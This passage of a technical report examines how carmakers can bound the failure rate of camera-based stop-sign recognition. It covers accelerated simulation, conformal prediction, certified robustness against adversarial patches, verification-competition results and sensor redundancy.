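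T = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) ÷ (λ₀ − ε)

The table uses a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and an ε of 10⁻⁸.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 95% | None |

The ordinary bound takes 30 million hours of driving. Engineers who start out 50% confident need no less than that, while those who start out 90% confident need only about a quarter as much. The method therefore greatly reduces the driving needed only when the engineers were nearly convinced at the start. Their confidence also needs good evidence separate from the driving record, and for a trained network, it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of one failure in 100 million hours. The formula is still useful to a regulator because it shows how much of a safety claim comes from the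 driving and how much from the engineers' judgement.

### Making rare events common in a simulator

Most driving is uneventful and provides little information about crashes. Accelerated simulation makes dangerous events far more common, then corrects for this by weighting each simulated crash. If an event x has probability p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulator, a crash in that event counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash.

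For example, suppose that one driver in 10,000 cuts in dangerously and that 1% of those cases end in a crash. The crash rate is one per million encounters, so seeing 100 crashes takes about 100 million encounters. If the simulator makes half of the drivers cut in dangerously, 100 crashes take only 20,000 runs. Each crash then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and the estimate is again one per million:

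100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

Choosing which behaviour to exaggerate is harder in real traffic, where a crash may depend on several vehicles over many seconds. Feng and colleagues published the best-known solution in *Nature* in 2023. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for reaching a goal, to train simulated drivers to make the manoeuvres most likely to cause a crash. The program learned only from critical moments. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, and reported that this evaluated the car 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

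*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, open-source driving software, in simulated naturalistic traffic. About 6,000 test episodes, which took 936 hours of wall-clock time, gave a rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, over 2,000 times the human rate the study uses. A few thousand episodes were enough to detect the problem because the crash rate was so high.

But the team gave the planning software the true positions of all surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the test couldn't include a crash caused by failing to detect a stop sign. Testing for that would require simulated images realistic enough for the vision model to make the same mistakes on them as on the road.

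Using simulation adds the assumption that the simulator matches reality in how often events happen and how the car reacts. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common in reality as in the simulator, the true crash rate in the example is also twice the estimate. More simulation won't reveal the error and will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

Attacks pose a more basic problem because nobody knows how often vehicles encounter altered signs. A simulator can estimate how often a sticker on a sign fools the vision system, but it can't estimate failures per hour without that exposure rate.

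Waymo also reconstructed real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These figures suggest that the cars would prevent many deaths, but a set of human drivers' crashes can't include the kinds that only software would cause.

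### Counting near-crashes

Near-crashes and other warning events, which researchers call surrogates, happen much more often than crashes. A manufacturer can estimate the crash rate from them:

crash rate = rate of near-crashes × chance that a near-crash becomes a crash

Suppose that a car has one near-crash every 1,000 miles and that one in 1,000 near-crashes becomes a crash. Estimating either rate to within 20% takes 96 events by Kalra and Paddock's formula, so the car would have to drive 96,000 miles to estimate its near-crash rate and 96 million miles to estimate its crash rate.

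Using near-crashes to reduce the amount of test driving requires knowing the chance that a near-crash becomes a crash. Researchers can estimate this chance from human drivers, but it may differ for software. A car that reacts quickly may have many near-crashes but very few crashes, while a car that fails to see a pedestrian may go straight from normal driving to a crash. A manufacturer could also estimate the crash rate by fitting a curve to how close the near-crashes came and extrapolating to contact, but this is useful only if crashes are extreme versions of the same events.

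When a sign reader misses a stop sign at an empty junction, the car won't brake hard or swerve, so its log contains no near-crash. Missed signs are a better surrogate, and a car with a map can count them. The sign-reader target above already uses this surrogate, assuming one death per 100,000 missed signs. But counting ordinary missed signs would underestimate the harm from attacks, by a factor of 1,000 on the figures assumed in the earlier budget.

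### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often that set contains the right one. This doesn't make the model more accurate, but if the set for a sign contains both "stop" and "speed limit 45", the car can slow down and prepare to stop.

The usual method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of labelled images the model didn't train on. Suppose that it has 999 images and that the manufacturer wants 99% coverage. The steps are:

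1. Run the model on each calibration image and record a score of 1 minus the probability the model gives to the correct label. A high score means that the correct label looked unlikely to the model.
2. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest as the threshold. With n images and an allowed error of α, its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new image, put every label whose score is no higher than the threshold into the set.

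If the threshold is 0.93, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%.

If the new image is of the same kind as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will produce large sets.

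The images have to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 1,000 images would have been equally likely. Independent random draws from the same roads meet this condition. It fails if the calibration images come from summer and the new one from winter, because the new image is then more likely to have some ranks than others. It also fails if the calibration images are many frames of a few signs, because a new sign differs from those signs more than the frames of one sign differ from one another.

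Even with exchangeable images, the guarantee holds only on average across all images. If 95% of signs are in clear weather and 5% are in fog, coverage of 99.9% in clear weather and 82% in fog still gives 99% overall. A manufacturer can calibrate separately for fog if it has enough foggy images.

Conformal prediction also needs a lot of data. With n calibration images, the smallest error rate it can guarantee without including every label in its prediction set is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing an error rate of one in 6,000 requires at least 5,999 images, and one in 600,000 requires 599,999. These are about a third of the numbers from the 3/n rule, partly because the conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets and doesn't give 95% confidence that the error rate holds for the particular set the manufacturer collected.

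An altered sign breaks the exchangeability condition because someone has chosen the change to give the correct label a high score. Gendler, Weng and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (2022). If no perturbation of a defined size can raise the correct label's score by more than Δ, the manufacturer adds Δ to the threshold. A correct label that scores below the old threshold on the clean image must then score below the new one on the altered image, so the set still contains the correct label at least 99% of the time.

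With a Δ of 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.93 to 0.98 and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 2%. A larger Δ can make the sets too large to be useful. If "stop" appears in the set for every sign, the car will never miss a stop sign, but it will also slow down for speed limit signs.

Finding a valid Δ requires a proof about the model, and small errors in the proof can invalidate the guarantee. The 2022 method estimated the scores by random sampling, and Yan, Romano and Weng showed in 2024 that its guarantee didn't account for the error in those estimates. They corrected this, but the guarantee still covers only perturbations within the defined size, so it excludes a bag over the sign or a sticker that exceeds the limit.

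### Why attackers make old evidence unreliable

The clean-record bound depends on the failure rate staying the same, and attackers can change that rate overnight.

If a fleet drives ten million hours in a year without a successful attack, and its engineers would have recognised any that occurred, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is 3 successful attacks per ten million hours. If someone then publishes a pattern that works, attacks could become more frequent, and the limit calculated from that year's driving may no longer hold.

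The manufacturer has to start counting again from the day the pattern appeared. At the same pace, the fleet drives about 190,000 hours in a week, so after a week without failures the upper limit on the failure rate is 52 times the old one. The manufacturer may not know when to restart the count, because attackers can share a pattern privately. An attacker can also test patterns on his own car for months without leaving anything in other cars' logs, so a clean record in those logs doesn't rule out such testing.

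Monitoring can shorten the delay. If each car in the fleet passes six stop signs an hour and misses one in 6,000, the fleet has about 27 ordinary misses a day. Ten more misses would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in the daily total. But ordinary misses are spread over thousands of junctions, so several at one sign on the same day would stand out. An engineer would still have to look at the pictures to tell a sticker from an overgrown hedge, and monitoring raises the alarm only after cars have missed the sign.

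The results of worst-case tests also become out of date when someone invents a better attack, but the manufacturer can repeat the tests without waiting for attackers to act.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The statistical argument also holds only if the car stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message reproduced by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says that RAND's conclusion is right for someone whose only evidence is accident-free driving, and that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Retraining a sign reader can change every weight in the model, so strictly speaking the new version has no driving record.

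Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers also pool different versions when they study features such as automatic braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's record so far. To decide whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on separate tests and a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe.

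The mileage for one release would be small. Waymo's latest report covers about 50 million more miles than the previous one, according to Infobae, and the two are about three months apart. If we assume the company updates its software monthly, each release would have about 17 million miles. Even with no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 18 per 100 million miles, over 16 times the US rate. Reaching 275 million miles on one release would take about 16 months, and the company couldn't fix anything in the software during that time.

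Manufacturers should fix known faults even if doing so invalidates their earlier statistics. Bishop, writing about safety-critical software in general, argues that one can claim better safety than testing alone would show by accounting for repairs to faults found in operation and for other safeguards that may prevent an accident. If engineers fix every fault perfectly after its first failure, each fault can cause only one failure, however long the fleet runs. The claim then depends on quick repairs that don't introduce new faults.

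The argument is weaker for attacks because the attacker can look for another pattern after a repair, and many cars may pass the altered sign before they receive the update.

For ordinary signs, a manufacturer can reuse some of its evidence from the old version by replaying recorded images through both the old and new versions. Suppose the old version read 18,000 independent stop signs without a miss, so its miss rate is below one in 6,000. If the new version gives the same answers as the old one on another 18,000 recorded signs, the two disagree on fewer than one in 6,000. The new version's miss rate is then below the sum of the two limits, one in 3,000, with at least 90% confidence.

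Comparing two versions of the model on recordings takes hours of computing instead of months of driving, but it doesn't put a limit on the failure rate under attack, because the recordings contain ordinary signs. The two versions can agree on every recorded sign and still react differently to an adversarial pattern computed for one version. An update may stop an old pattern from working or make a previously harmless one work, so the manufacturer has to repeat the attack tests on every release that changes the model.

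## Proving that a defined change to the image cannot alter the output

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack within a defined set of changes to the image can alter the model's output. It covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a sign reader that withstands a test attack might still be fooled by a better one. The manufacturer has to recompute the certificate after each software update, which takes computing time but no driving.

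### Three choices behind a certificate

Every certificate guarantees that the model's output has a specified property for a given input under every change in a defined set. Whoever computes the certificate chooses the input, the set and the property.

A proof usually applies to one labelled test image. A proof for a photograph of a stop sign at 20 metres does not cover another stop sign, or the same sign at 19 metres. Researchers therefore try to certify every image in a test set and report the certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This share has a sampling error, like any other test result.

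Proofs can cover much more when a network has few inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues run an annual contest between verification programs. Their report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. These networks take only five numbers as input, so one proof can cover a range of aircraft states. A network that reads road signs takes many thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down which of all possible images show a stop sign.

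The most common set of changes allows each pixel value to change by at most ε. Another limits the perturbation's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A patch set allows any change inside a square of a given size.

The proof usually shows that the correct label keeps the highest score. Proving only that the label doesn't change would be weaker, because a model that calls every image a stop sign would get a certificate for all of them.

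### A proof for a network with two inputs

The leading verification programs use bound propagation with branch and bound. A made-up network shows how it works. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the changes to two pixels, each between −1 and 1 brightness step. Two neurons compute:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

The score for "stop" leads the next-best label by:

s = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

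On the unaltered image, the lead s is 2.5. A certificate requires s to stay above zero for all of the infinitely many allowed changes.

The simplest method tracks the range of each quantity. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and s is at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The proof fails, but this doesn't mean that an attack exists. The calculation allowed both neurons to reach 2 at once, which would require x₂ to be both 1 and −1.

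Bounding each neuron's output with a straight line preserves such connections. Between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 2)/2. Adding the lines for both neurons gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. The lead is therefore at least 0.5 − x₁, but this bound can still be as low as −0.5.

The program now branches, which means that it splits the problem at the bend of one neuron and treats each side separately:

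1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so s ≥ 0.5. This case is finished.
2. If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁. With the line for h₂, s ≥ 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which could be −0.5, so the program splits again at the bend of the other neuron.
   - If z₂ ≤ 0, then s = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.5.
   - If z₂ ≥ 0, then s = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5.

These cases cover every allowed change, so "stop" always wins by at least 0.5. If each pixel could change by 1.5 steps, x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0 would give "stop" a lead of −0.5, so no proof would exist. That input is an adversarial example. Verification programs search for such counterexamples as well as for proofs. If they find neither in the time allowed, it remains unknown whether an allowed change can alter the output.

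Each split can double the number of cases, so splitting 20 neurons could produce over a million. The programs try to split the most useful neurons first and drop a case as soon as its bound is good enough. In the 2026 contest, a deliberately basic program that used lines without any splitting proved 544 properties and the winner proved 1,982, although the winner also ran on a graphics processor.

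### What random noise can certify

Randomised smoothing works with any model, however large, because it never looks inside. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for the usual version. It builds a new classifier out of an existing one:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
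2. Classify each copy and return the most common label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p for the probability that a noisy copy gets that label.
4. If p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than R can change the most probable label, where R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The proof considers the worst model that fits the measured p. When an attacker shifts the image by a perturbation of length d, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it but still overlaps the original distribution. The shift does the most harm if all the model's errors lie beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the probability of the right label falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

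With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples. By the 3/n rule, if the network labels all of 300 noisy copies "stop", then p is at least 0.99 with 95% confidence, and the certificate holds with the same confidence. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 1.8 million copies without an error.

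The earlier formula for the nearest error also gives 1.16 when 1% of noisy copies are misread. In that formula, 1.16 is the greatest possible distance from the image to the original model's nearest error. The smoothed model's answer cannot change at any smaller distance, so voting over noisy copies has made the classifier at least as robust as the original model could be with that error rate.

Whether 1.16 is a large change depends on how the attacker distributes it. An attacker who spreads it evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image can change each value by 0.003, or about three quarters of one brightness step. If the attacker changes values by 0.5 each, the limit is five values, which is less than two pixels.

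A sticker that covers 1% of the image alters 1,505 values. If each changes by 0.5, the perturbation's length is:

0.5 × √1,505 = 19.4

This is nearly 17 times the certified radius. Certifying it with p still at 0.99 would require noise with a standard deviation of 8.3 on pixel values that span a range of only 1, and no model could recognize a sign under that much noise. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, but a sticker also changes more pixel values in a larger image, so the length of that change grows too.

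Even modest noise reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images against perturbations shorter than 0.5, but only 12% against those shorter than 3. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% in the first setting to 44% in the second. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify sets of other shapes, and have proved limits on what smoothing can do.

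### Covering every place a sticker could be

A sticker affects only one part of the image, and a defence can make use of this. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a method that covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the classifier's answers. The method works with any image classifier and allows the patch to change the pixels it covers by any amount.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied a masking defense to German road signs. For images of 128 by 128 pixels and a patch of 20 by 20, they used 36 masks of 38 by 38 pixels in an overlapping grid, so that at least one mask completely hides the patch wherever it is.

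The defence first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise it takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds every mask to it in turn. If a copy keeps its label throughout, the defence returns that label, and if none does, it returns the majority label.

To certify a clean test image, the researchers check all 666 possible combinations of one or two masks. If the model reads the sign correctly every time, no patch of the defined size can change the defence's answer. The argument has three parts:

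- One mask hides the attacker's patch, and the masked picture is then the same as it would be without the patch. The model therefore reads it as "stop", whichever other mask is added. If all 36 copies agree, they must agree on "stop".
- A copy in the minority with a wrong label can't keep that label, because adding the mask that hides the patch turns the answer back to "stop".
- If a wrong label has the majority, the copy with the patch hidden is in the minority and keeps "stop" throughout, so the defence returns "stop".

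*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images and certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. When Saxena and colleagues applied it to road signs, they initially certified only 4.8% of images using a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard network with 23.6 million parameters, because a mask over the middle of a sign can hide the digits that distinguish a limit of 30 from one of 80. With a smaller network, they certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

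Training the models on images that already had two masks over them raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy to 60.0%. Its ordinary accuracy with the defence was 93.7%, down from 96.1%. The team used 2,000 test images, trained each model once and applied all patches digitally. The defence may work better on stop signs than on speed limit signs because stop signs have an unusual shape, but the study has no separate figure for them.

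If the picture is cropped tightly around a sign 75 centimetres wide (an assumed size), the certificate covers only one square sticker with sides of about 12 centimetres. The defence also runs the classifier between 36 and 666 times per picture. At an assumed 30 frames per second, that is about 1,100 to 20,000 runs a second for a single sign.

Several later methods deal with particular limits of the original:

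- *CertMask*, by Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), needs only one round of masks, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks and not to its square. The team reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on three collections of ordinary photographs.
- *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends patch certificates to classifiers that give an image several labels, which is closer to a street scene than a picture of one sign.
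- *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking method that can certify recovery of the right label from an image that already contains a patch.

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label. A manufacturer has such images in its laboratory, but a car on the road has only the picture its camera took, which may already contain an attacker's sticker. Certificates based on distance avoid this problem because the distance between two images is the same in both directions. If the smoothed model's answer can't change within a distance of 1.16 from the received image, and the attacker's perturbation was smaller than that, the model would have given the same answer for the original image.

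### What verification programs proved in 2026

The contest has grown quickly. In 2025, the main track had eight teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results list 13 programs and 24 benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

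The table shows the winner's results on the benchmarks most relevant to cameras.

| Benchmark | Size of model | Changes allowed | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps per pixel value | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Object detector | Cut-down YOLOv2, images of 52 by 52 pixels | Limited changes to pixel values | 72 | 66 | 0 |
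| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 1 step per pixel value | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 100 | 93 | 6 |

The road-sign result is the most discouraging for a carmaker. The two better sign-reading networks were over 95% accurate on ordinary German signs, yet no program proved in any case that the output would stay the same, even for a change of one brightness step. An ordinary network trained for robustness might do better, because these were binary networks, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1, and only three of the 13 programs settled any cases. However, 36 of the 45 cases had real counterexamples, meaning that an allowed change did alter the output, so difficult proofs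 were not the main problem.

The detector result is more encouraging. The property tested was whether the detector would still place at least one sufficiently confident box on the same object, which is what a defence against hiding attacks needs. But the network was much smaller than the original YOLOv2, and a distant sign would cover very few pixels in an image only 52 pixels wide.

The winner proved all 18 cases for a network with 138 million parameters, so size alone doesn't determine whether a proof is possible. But some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change.

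None of these proportions is a certified accuracy, because the benchmark designers chose the questions. For the vision transformers, they removed images that a basic method could already certify and images they had found an attack for.

Verification programs also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished program gave 955 such answers, which its author attributes partly to a late bug, and another gave 94. The winner gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

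Some faulty proofs may go unnoticed, because the organisers can reject a claimed proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with the winner's 123. Nobody refuted any of ACT's proofs, but the benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose faulty ones, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

Developers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it gave no wrong answers. A regulator would still want a better reason to trust a proof than the program's past score. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of having each program output its proof in a form that others can check. That would help because a small, separate checker is much easier to inspect than a large verification program.

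A proof may also fail to hold on the chip that runs the network, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Rounding could change the answer near the boundary between two labels, so a manufacturer should leave a margin for rounding error and verify the version of the network that the car will run.

### Certified accuracy and surviving an attack

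Researchers also measure robust accuracy by attacking a model and calculating the share of images it still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on accuracy against the strongest possible attack, because a better attack could only lower it. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, because some images without a proof may still be safe.

Accuracy under a tested attack can be much higher than the accuracy a certificate guarantees. Before the special training, Saxena and colleagues' ResNet-50 with its defence read 74.6% of patched signs correctly, but only 4.8% had a certificate. After the training, the figures were 85.7% and 60.0%. The 74.6% and 85.7% come from one attack, which put the patch in a random place and optimised it against the undefended model. An attacker who took the defence into account might do much better, but could not push the trained model's accuracy on those test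 images below 60.0% without using a larger patch or more than one.

Evtimov and colleagues note that attackers have repeatedly defeated defences with high measured scores when they knew how those defences worked. A manufacturer that reports robust accuracy should therefore state which of the two limits it means and, if the figure was measured, which attack it used.

The table lists only certified results. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes.

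| Test images and method | Changes covered | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network called CNN-7 | 2 steps per pixel value | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-7 | 8 steps per pixel value | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, wider CNN-7 | 1 step per pixel value | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | Length below 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, smoothing (2019) | Length below 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
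| ImageNet, PatchCleanser | One square patch, 2% of the image | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| German road signs, ResNet-50 with masks | One square patch, 2.4% of the image | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The rows can't be ranked because the images and the allowed changes differ. Within CIFAR-10, raising the allowed change from 2 steps to 8 lowers ordinary accuracy by 26 points, and a loss that large would be noticeable to a carmaker on every drive.

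Verifier timeouts can also make it unclear which model is more robust. At 2 steps on CIFAR-10, the verifier certified 66.0% of images for the standard CNN-7 and left 6.6% undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the model's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided, so the true figure is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wider network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust.

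These figures fall well short of the earlier attack budget, which allowed at most one attack in three to succeed at 3 attacks per million hours. A certified accuracy of 60% leaves up to 40% of signs open to attack, even by a single small patch. An attacker could also look for a sign without a certificate. At 150 encounters per million hours, the manufacturer would need to certify more than 99% of signs.

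### Stickers, light and weather outside the set

Evtimov and colleagues argued in 2020 that known defences give no guarantee against the attacks most likely in practice, which rarely consist of tiny changes to pixel values.

A physical attack can still fall within a certified set, because the proof depends only on how the pixels change, not what changed them. But physical attacks usually make large changes. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) also describes attacks that put a transparent film over the lens, which can affect the whole picture.

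| What happens at the stop sign | Do the certificates described here cover it? |
|---|---|
| One small sticker with any pattern | Yes, for images with a patch certificate |
| Several separate stickers | No, if the certificate assumes one patch |
| A bag over the sign | No |
| A shadow or projected pattern across the sign | Only if it fits inside the patch |
| A film on the camera lens | Only if the change is very faint |
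| A slightly different camera position | Yes, for movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Fog or rain | Only for pictures that a chosen model of fog or rain can produce |

The objection is too strong for small stickers today, since PatchCleanser appeared a year later, but it still holds for most of the other rows. The well-known black and white stickers on a stop sign covered several separate areas, so a certificate for a single patch wouldn't have applied to them either.

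Researchers have responded by certifying changes that happen in real scenes. For the contest's moving-camera benchmark, they calculated how dark and how bright each pixel could become as the camera moved, and verified the network for every picture between those limits. This is safe but wasteful, because most of those pictures don't correspond to any camera position. The method can also cover only tiny movements. If each proof covers 0.01 millimetres in either direction, it takes 50,000 proofs to cover a one-metre approach along a single line.

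Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the vision model and verify the two as one network. The inputs are then a few meaningful numbers, such as the angle of view, and the proof covers every picture the generator makes from them. One contest benchmark did this for handwritten digits distorted by shearing, and the best programs settled all 72 cases, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8.

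The contest also includes a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Nine programs settled all 60 cases, proving for 59 of them that the controller's output stayed within set limits. Of these examples, this one comes closest to a guarantee about a whole manoeuvre, because the inputs describe where the aircraft is rather than how much each pixel changes.

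But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so whether it applies to real fog depends, as with a simulation, on how closely the generated fog matches it. An attacker can also use patterns that the generator never produces.

### Accepting a small probability of error

Probabilistic robustness guarantees that a change chosen at random from a defined set causes an error with probability below δ. It does not guarantee that every change in the set is harmless. A manufacturer could generate 3,000 random combinations of angle, rain and dirt for one sign. If the model reads every one correctly, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the error probability for that sign is below one in 1,000. This test works for a model of any size and needs no access to its weights.

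Two of the contest's programs, NNV and its successor n2v, offer a related option based on conformal prediction, which handles larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports a property as proved after searching only a sample of the possible inputs, and its author calls those results "high-confidence but unsound". A buyer who receives a list of "verified" properties should therefore ask which of them have been formally proved.

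For weather and dirt, a probabilistic guarantee may be more useful than a strict one. A strict certificate fails if any arrangement of raindrops hides the sign, even one that would occur once in a billion drives. But the manufacturer has to choose a realistic distribution of conditions, because a result averaged over light rain is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a storm.

The same guarantee is weak against attacks because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. A model could give the correct output for all 3,000 random variations and still fail on a pattern that someone computed in a few hours.

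Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but its guarantee covers the worst case. The samples measure how often the original model is right on noisy images, and the theorem converts that probability into a distance within which no perturbation can change the answer. No comparable theorem exists for sampled fog or dirt unless the defence, when in use, also votes over the model's answers on versions of the image with random fog or dirt. For those changes, the manufacturer therefore has to decide whether it needs protection against conditions that arise by chance or against ones chosen by an attacker.

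## Keeping the vehicle safe when a camera is deceived

A car can still avoid running a stop sign that its camera misses. Designers can give the car a second source of information, have it check whether the camera's output makes sense, and make it slow down when something looks wrong. With these safeguards, a system can meet a safety target that no single model meets. Each safeguard can fail too, so the system's safety depends on how often they all fail at once.

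### What each safeguard does for a stop sign

Most safeguards help more against one kind of attack than the other.

| Safeguard | Stop sign hidden from the camera | False stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera with the same model | Little help: it films the same stickers | Little help |
| Radar and lidar | Can't read the sign, but can detect crossing traffic | Lidar can show that a projected sign has no plate |
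| Map | Supplies the sign, if the map has it | Shows that no sign is expected there |
| Tracking over time | One good view is enough to store the sign | Helps if the car needs several detections |
| Plausibility checks | A stop line or a junction suggests a missing sign | Size, height and movement expose many fakes |
| Slowing or stopping | Limits the harm | May be just what the attacker wants |

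Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may detect an eight-sided plate on a post, but it can't reliably read the text on it. Radar can't read the text at all. At a junction, both sensors are useful mainly because they can detect a lorry coming from the side after the car has missed the stop sign.

Besides the camera, the map is usually the only source of information about the sign itself. Suppose that the camera misses one stop sign in 6,000, the map lacks one in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If the car stops whenever either source reports a sign, it misses one sign in six million. If it stops only when both agree, it misses about one in 860, which is worse than using the camera alone. The first rule protects against hidden signs, but requiring agreement protects against false ones, so a compromise is to stop when both report a sign, and to slow down and look for traffic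 when only one does.

Once an attacker has a pattern that always fools the camera, only the map is left, and the car misses one altered sign in 1,000 instead of one in six million. That would meet the limit of one in 150 from the earlier attack budget, but not the limit of one in 1,500. The attacker can also choose a sign that isn't on the map, such as a temporary one at roadworks. To find such a sign, he only has to cover signs with bags, drive his own car past them and see which ones the dashboard no longer shows.

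Some maps also depend on the cameras they are used to check. Mobileye builds its maps with data from the cameras in customers' cars. If enough cars miss an altered sign, the software might treat the sign as gone and delete it. A manufacturer should require other evidence, such as a person's review of the images, before removing a stop sign from the map.

Plausibility checks compare a detected sign with what engineers know about real signs, such as their size. A sign of width W at distance Z covers f × W ÷ Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a 75-centimetre stop sign 25 metres away covers 30 pixels. If an object covers 30 pixels but lidar places it at 10 metres, it is only 30 centimetres wide and is more likely to be a print on someone's shirt than a real sign. The check can't detect a full-size fake on a post, but most human drivers would stop for one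 too.

### How shared failures undo redundancy

Suppose that a car has two separate sensing channels, that either one is enough to drive safely, and that each fails in one hour out of 10,000. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a power fault or heavy spray. These common-cause failures alone happen at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, per hour.

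| Share of failures that affect both channels | Rate at which both fail, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

IEC 61508's hardware guidance assumes that roughly 1% to 10% of failures in a pair of sensors have a shared cause. At 1%, a manufacturer should look for shared causes to make a car safer, since eliminating every case where both sensors fail independently would reduce the total number of joint failures by only about 1%.

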